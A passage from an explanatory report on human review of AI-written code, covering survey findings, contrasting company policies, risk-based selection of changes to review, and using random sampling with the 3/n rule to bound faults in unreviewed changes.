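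Reviewers can also concentrate on the changes or questions that matter most. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Organisations differ sharply on how much code people should review. The software company StrongDM forbids people to review its AI-written code, while the Debian project's guidelines require a person to review every pull request.

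Choosing what to review by risk works only if people can tell in advance which changes are risky, and size is a poor guide. In Bun, a single number left room for 64 filenames instead of 2,048, which broke some real projects. A rule that approved short, routine-looking changes without review could have missed the error. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began approving some changes automatically, but so much else changed at the same time that the flat revert rate is weak evidence of whether its rule was good.

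He and colleagues advise firms to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads. Random checks would show whether this policy is working. If a firm checks 60 randomly chosen changes that skipped review and finds no serious faults, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share with a serious fault. That assumes the checker catches every serious fault. If they catch only half, as readers did in the older experiments, the limit is about 10%.
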